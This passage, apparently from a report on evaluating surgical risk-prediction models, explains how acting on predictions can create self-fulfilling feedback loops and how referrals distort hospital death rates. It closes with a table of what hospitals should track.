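Thirty-five more people die, but the model ranks patients better because nearly all the frail patients now die. The hospital's surgical audit results also improve, because the audit no longer includes these patients. If the developers retrain the model on the new data, it will predict a 95% risk for frail patients, which makes refusing them surgery look more reasonable.

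*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical example about a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, but doctors reserve the machine for patients with at least a 10% chance. Patients like this one go without it and die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for them. The hospital would never find out whether better machines had made the treatment worthwhile.

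A model's AUROC after adoption therefore doesn't show whether the model is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it, and the mix of patients stays the same, then acting on it has not changed any group's outcomes. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, but it would still be useful if it helped a hospital stop giving treatment that does no good. Outcomes would stay the same, but patients would avoid the burden of treatment and the hospital would save money. AIDPRO-CRC is designed to find this kind of benefit.

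### When referral changes the mix of patients

Suppose a local hospital operates on 1,000 patients a year, of whom 100 have a 10% risk of death and 900 have a 1% risk. It starts sending the 100 high-risk patients to a specialist centre, where their risk is 8%, including the risk of the journey.

| | Deaths before referral | Deaths after referral |
|---|---|---|
| Local hospital | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 9 of 900 (1.0%) |
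| Specialist centre | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 38 of 1,100 (3.5%) |
| Both hospitals | 49 of 2,000 | 47 of 2,000 |

The local hospital's death rate falls by almost half and the specialist centre appears to get worse, but the local hospital's remaining patients are no safer than before and the centre's original patients do just as well. The real benefit is two fewer deaths, which does not show up in either hospital's own figures.

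Comparing actual deaths with predicted risk helps show whether using the model improves outcomes, but not if doctors refer patients because of something the model leaves out. A local hospital that refers all its high-risk patients also has no high-risk operations with which to check the model's calibration, so it needs the specialist centre to report what happened to those patients.

### What a hospital should track

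A hospital needs to follow every patient for whom staff considered an operation, whether or not it went ahead there.

| What to track | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Deaths and complications among all patients considered for surgery, including those refused or transferred | Harm that an audit of operations misses |
| Refusals, transfers and delays at each level of predicted risk | Whether staff treat a high prediction as a reason to do less |
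| How often staff saw the prediction, and how often flagged patients received the planned care | Whether a disappointing result comes from the model or from nobody acting on it |
| Complications among patients the model did not flag | Whether the model is missing people |
| Calibration and AUROC, alongside the treatment each patient received | Changes in the patients or the data |
| Courses, intensive care beds and days of delay | What the extra care costs patients and the hospital |

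Ansari and colleagues show that if a model changes care only through its alerts, the complication rate among patients without an alert remains a fair test of the model. In the prehabilitation example, six of the 100 low-risk patients have a complication both before and after the hospital starts acting on the model. But this check would not reveal the harm in the perforated bowel example, because all the extra deaths are among flagged patients.

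Fosset and colleagues warn that tracking outcomes can show that results have changed but not that the model caused the change. A hospital with 30 surgeons, for example, could get better evidence by drawing lots to choose 15 who get the model six months before the others. Six months would probably be too short to detect a fall in complications, but the comparison could show whether surgeons with the model refuse more operations or send different patients for prehabilitation.
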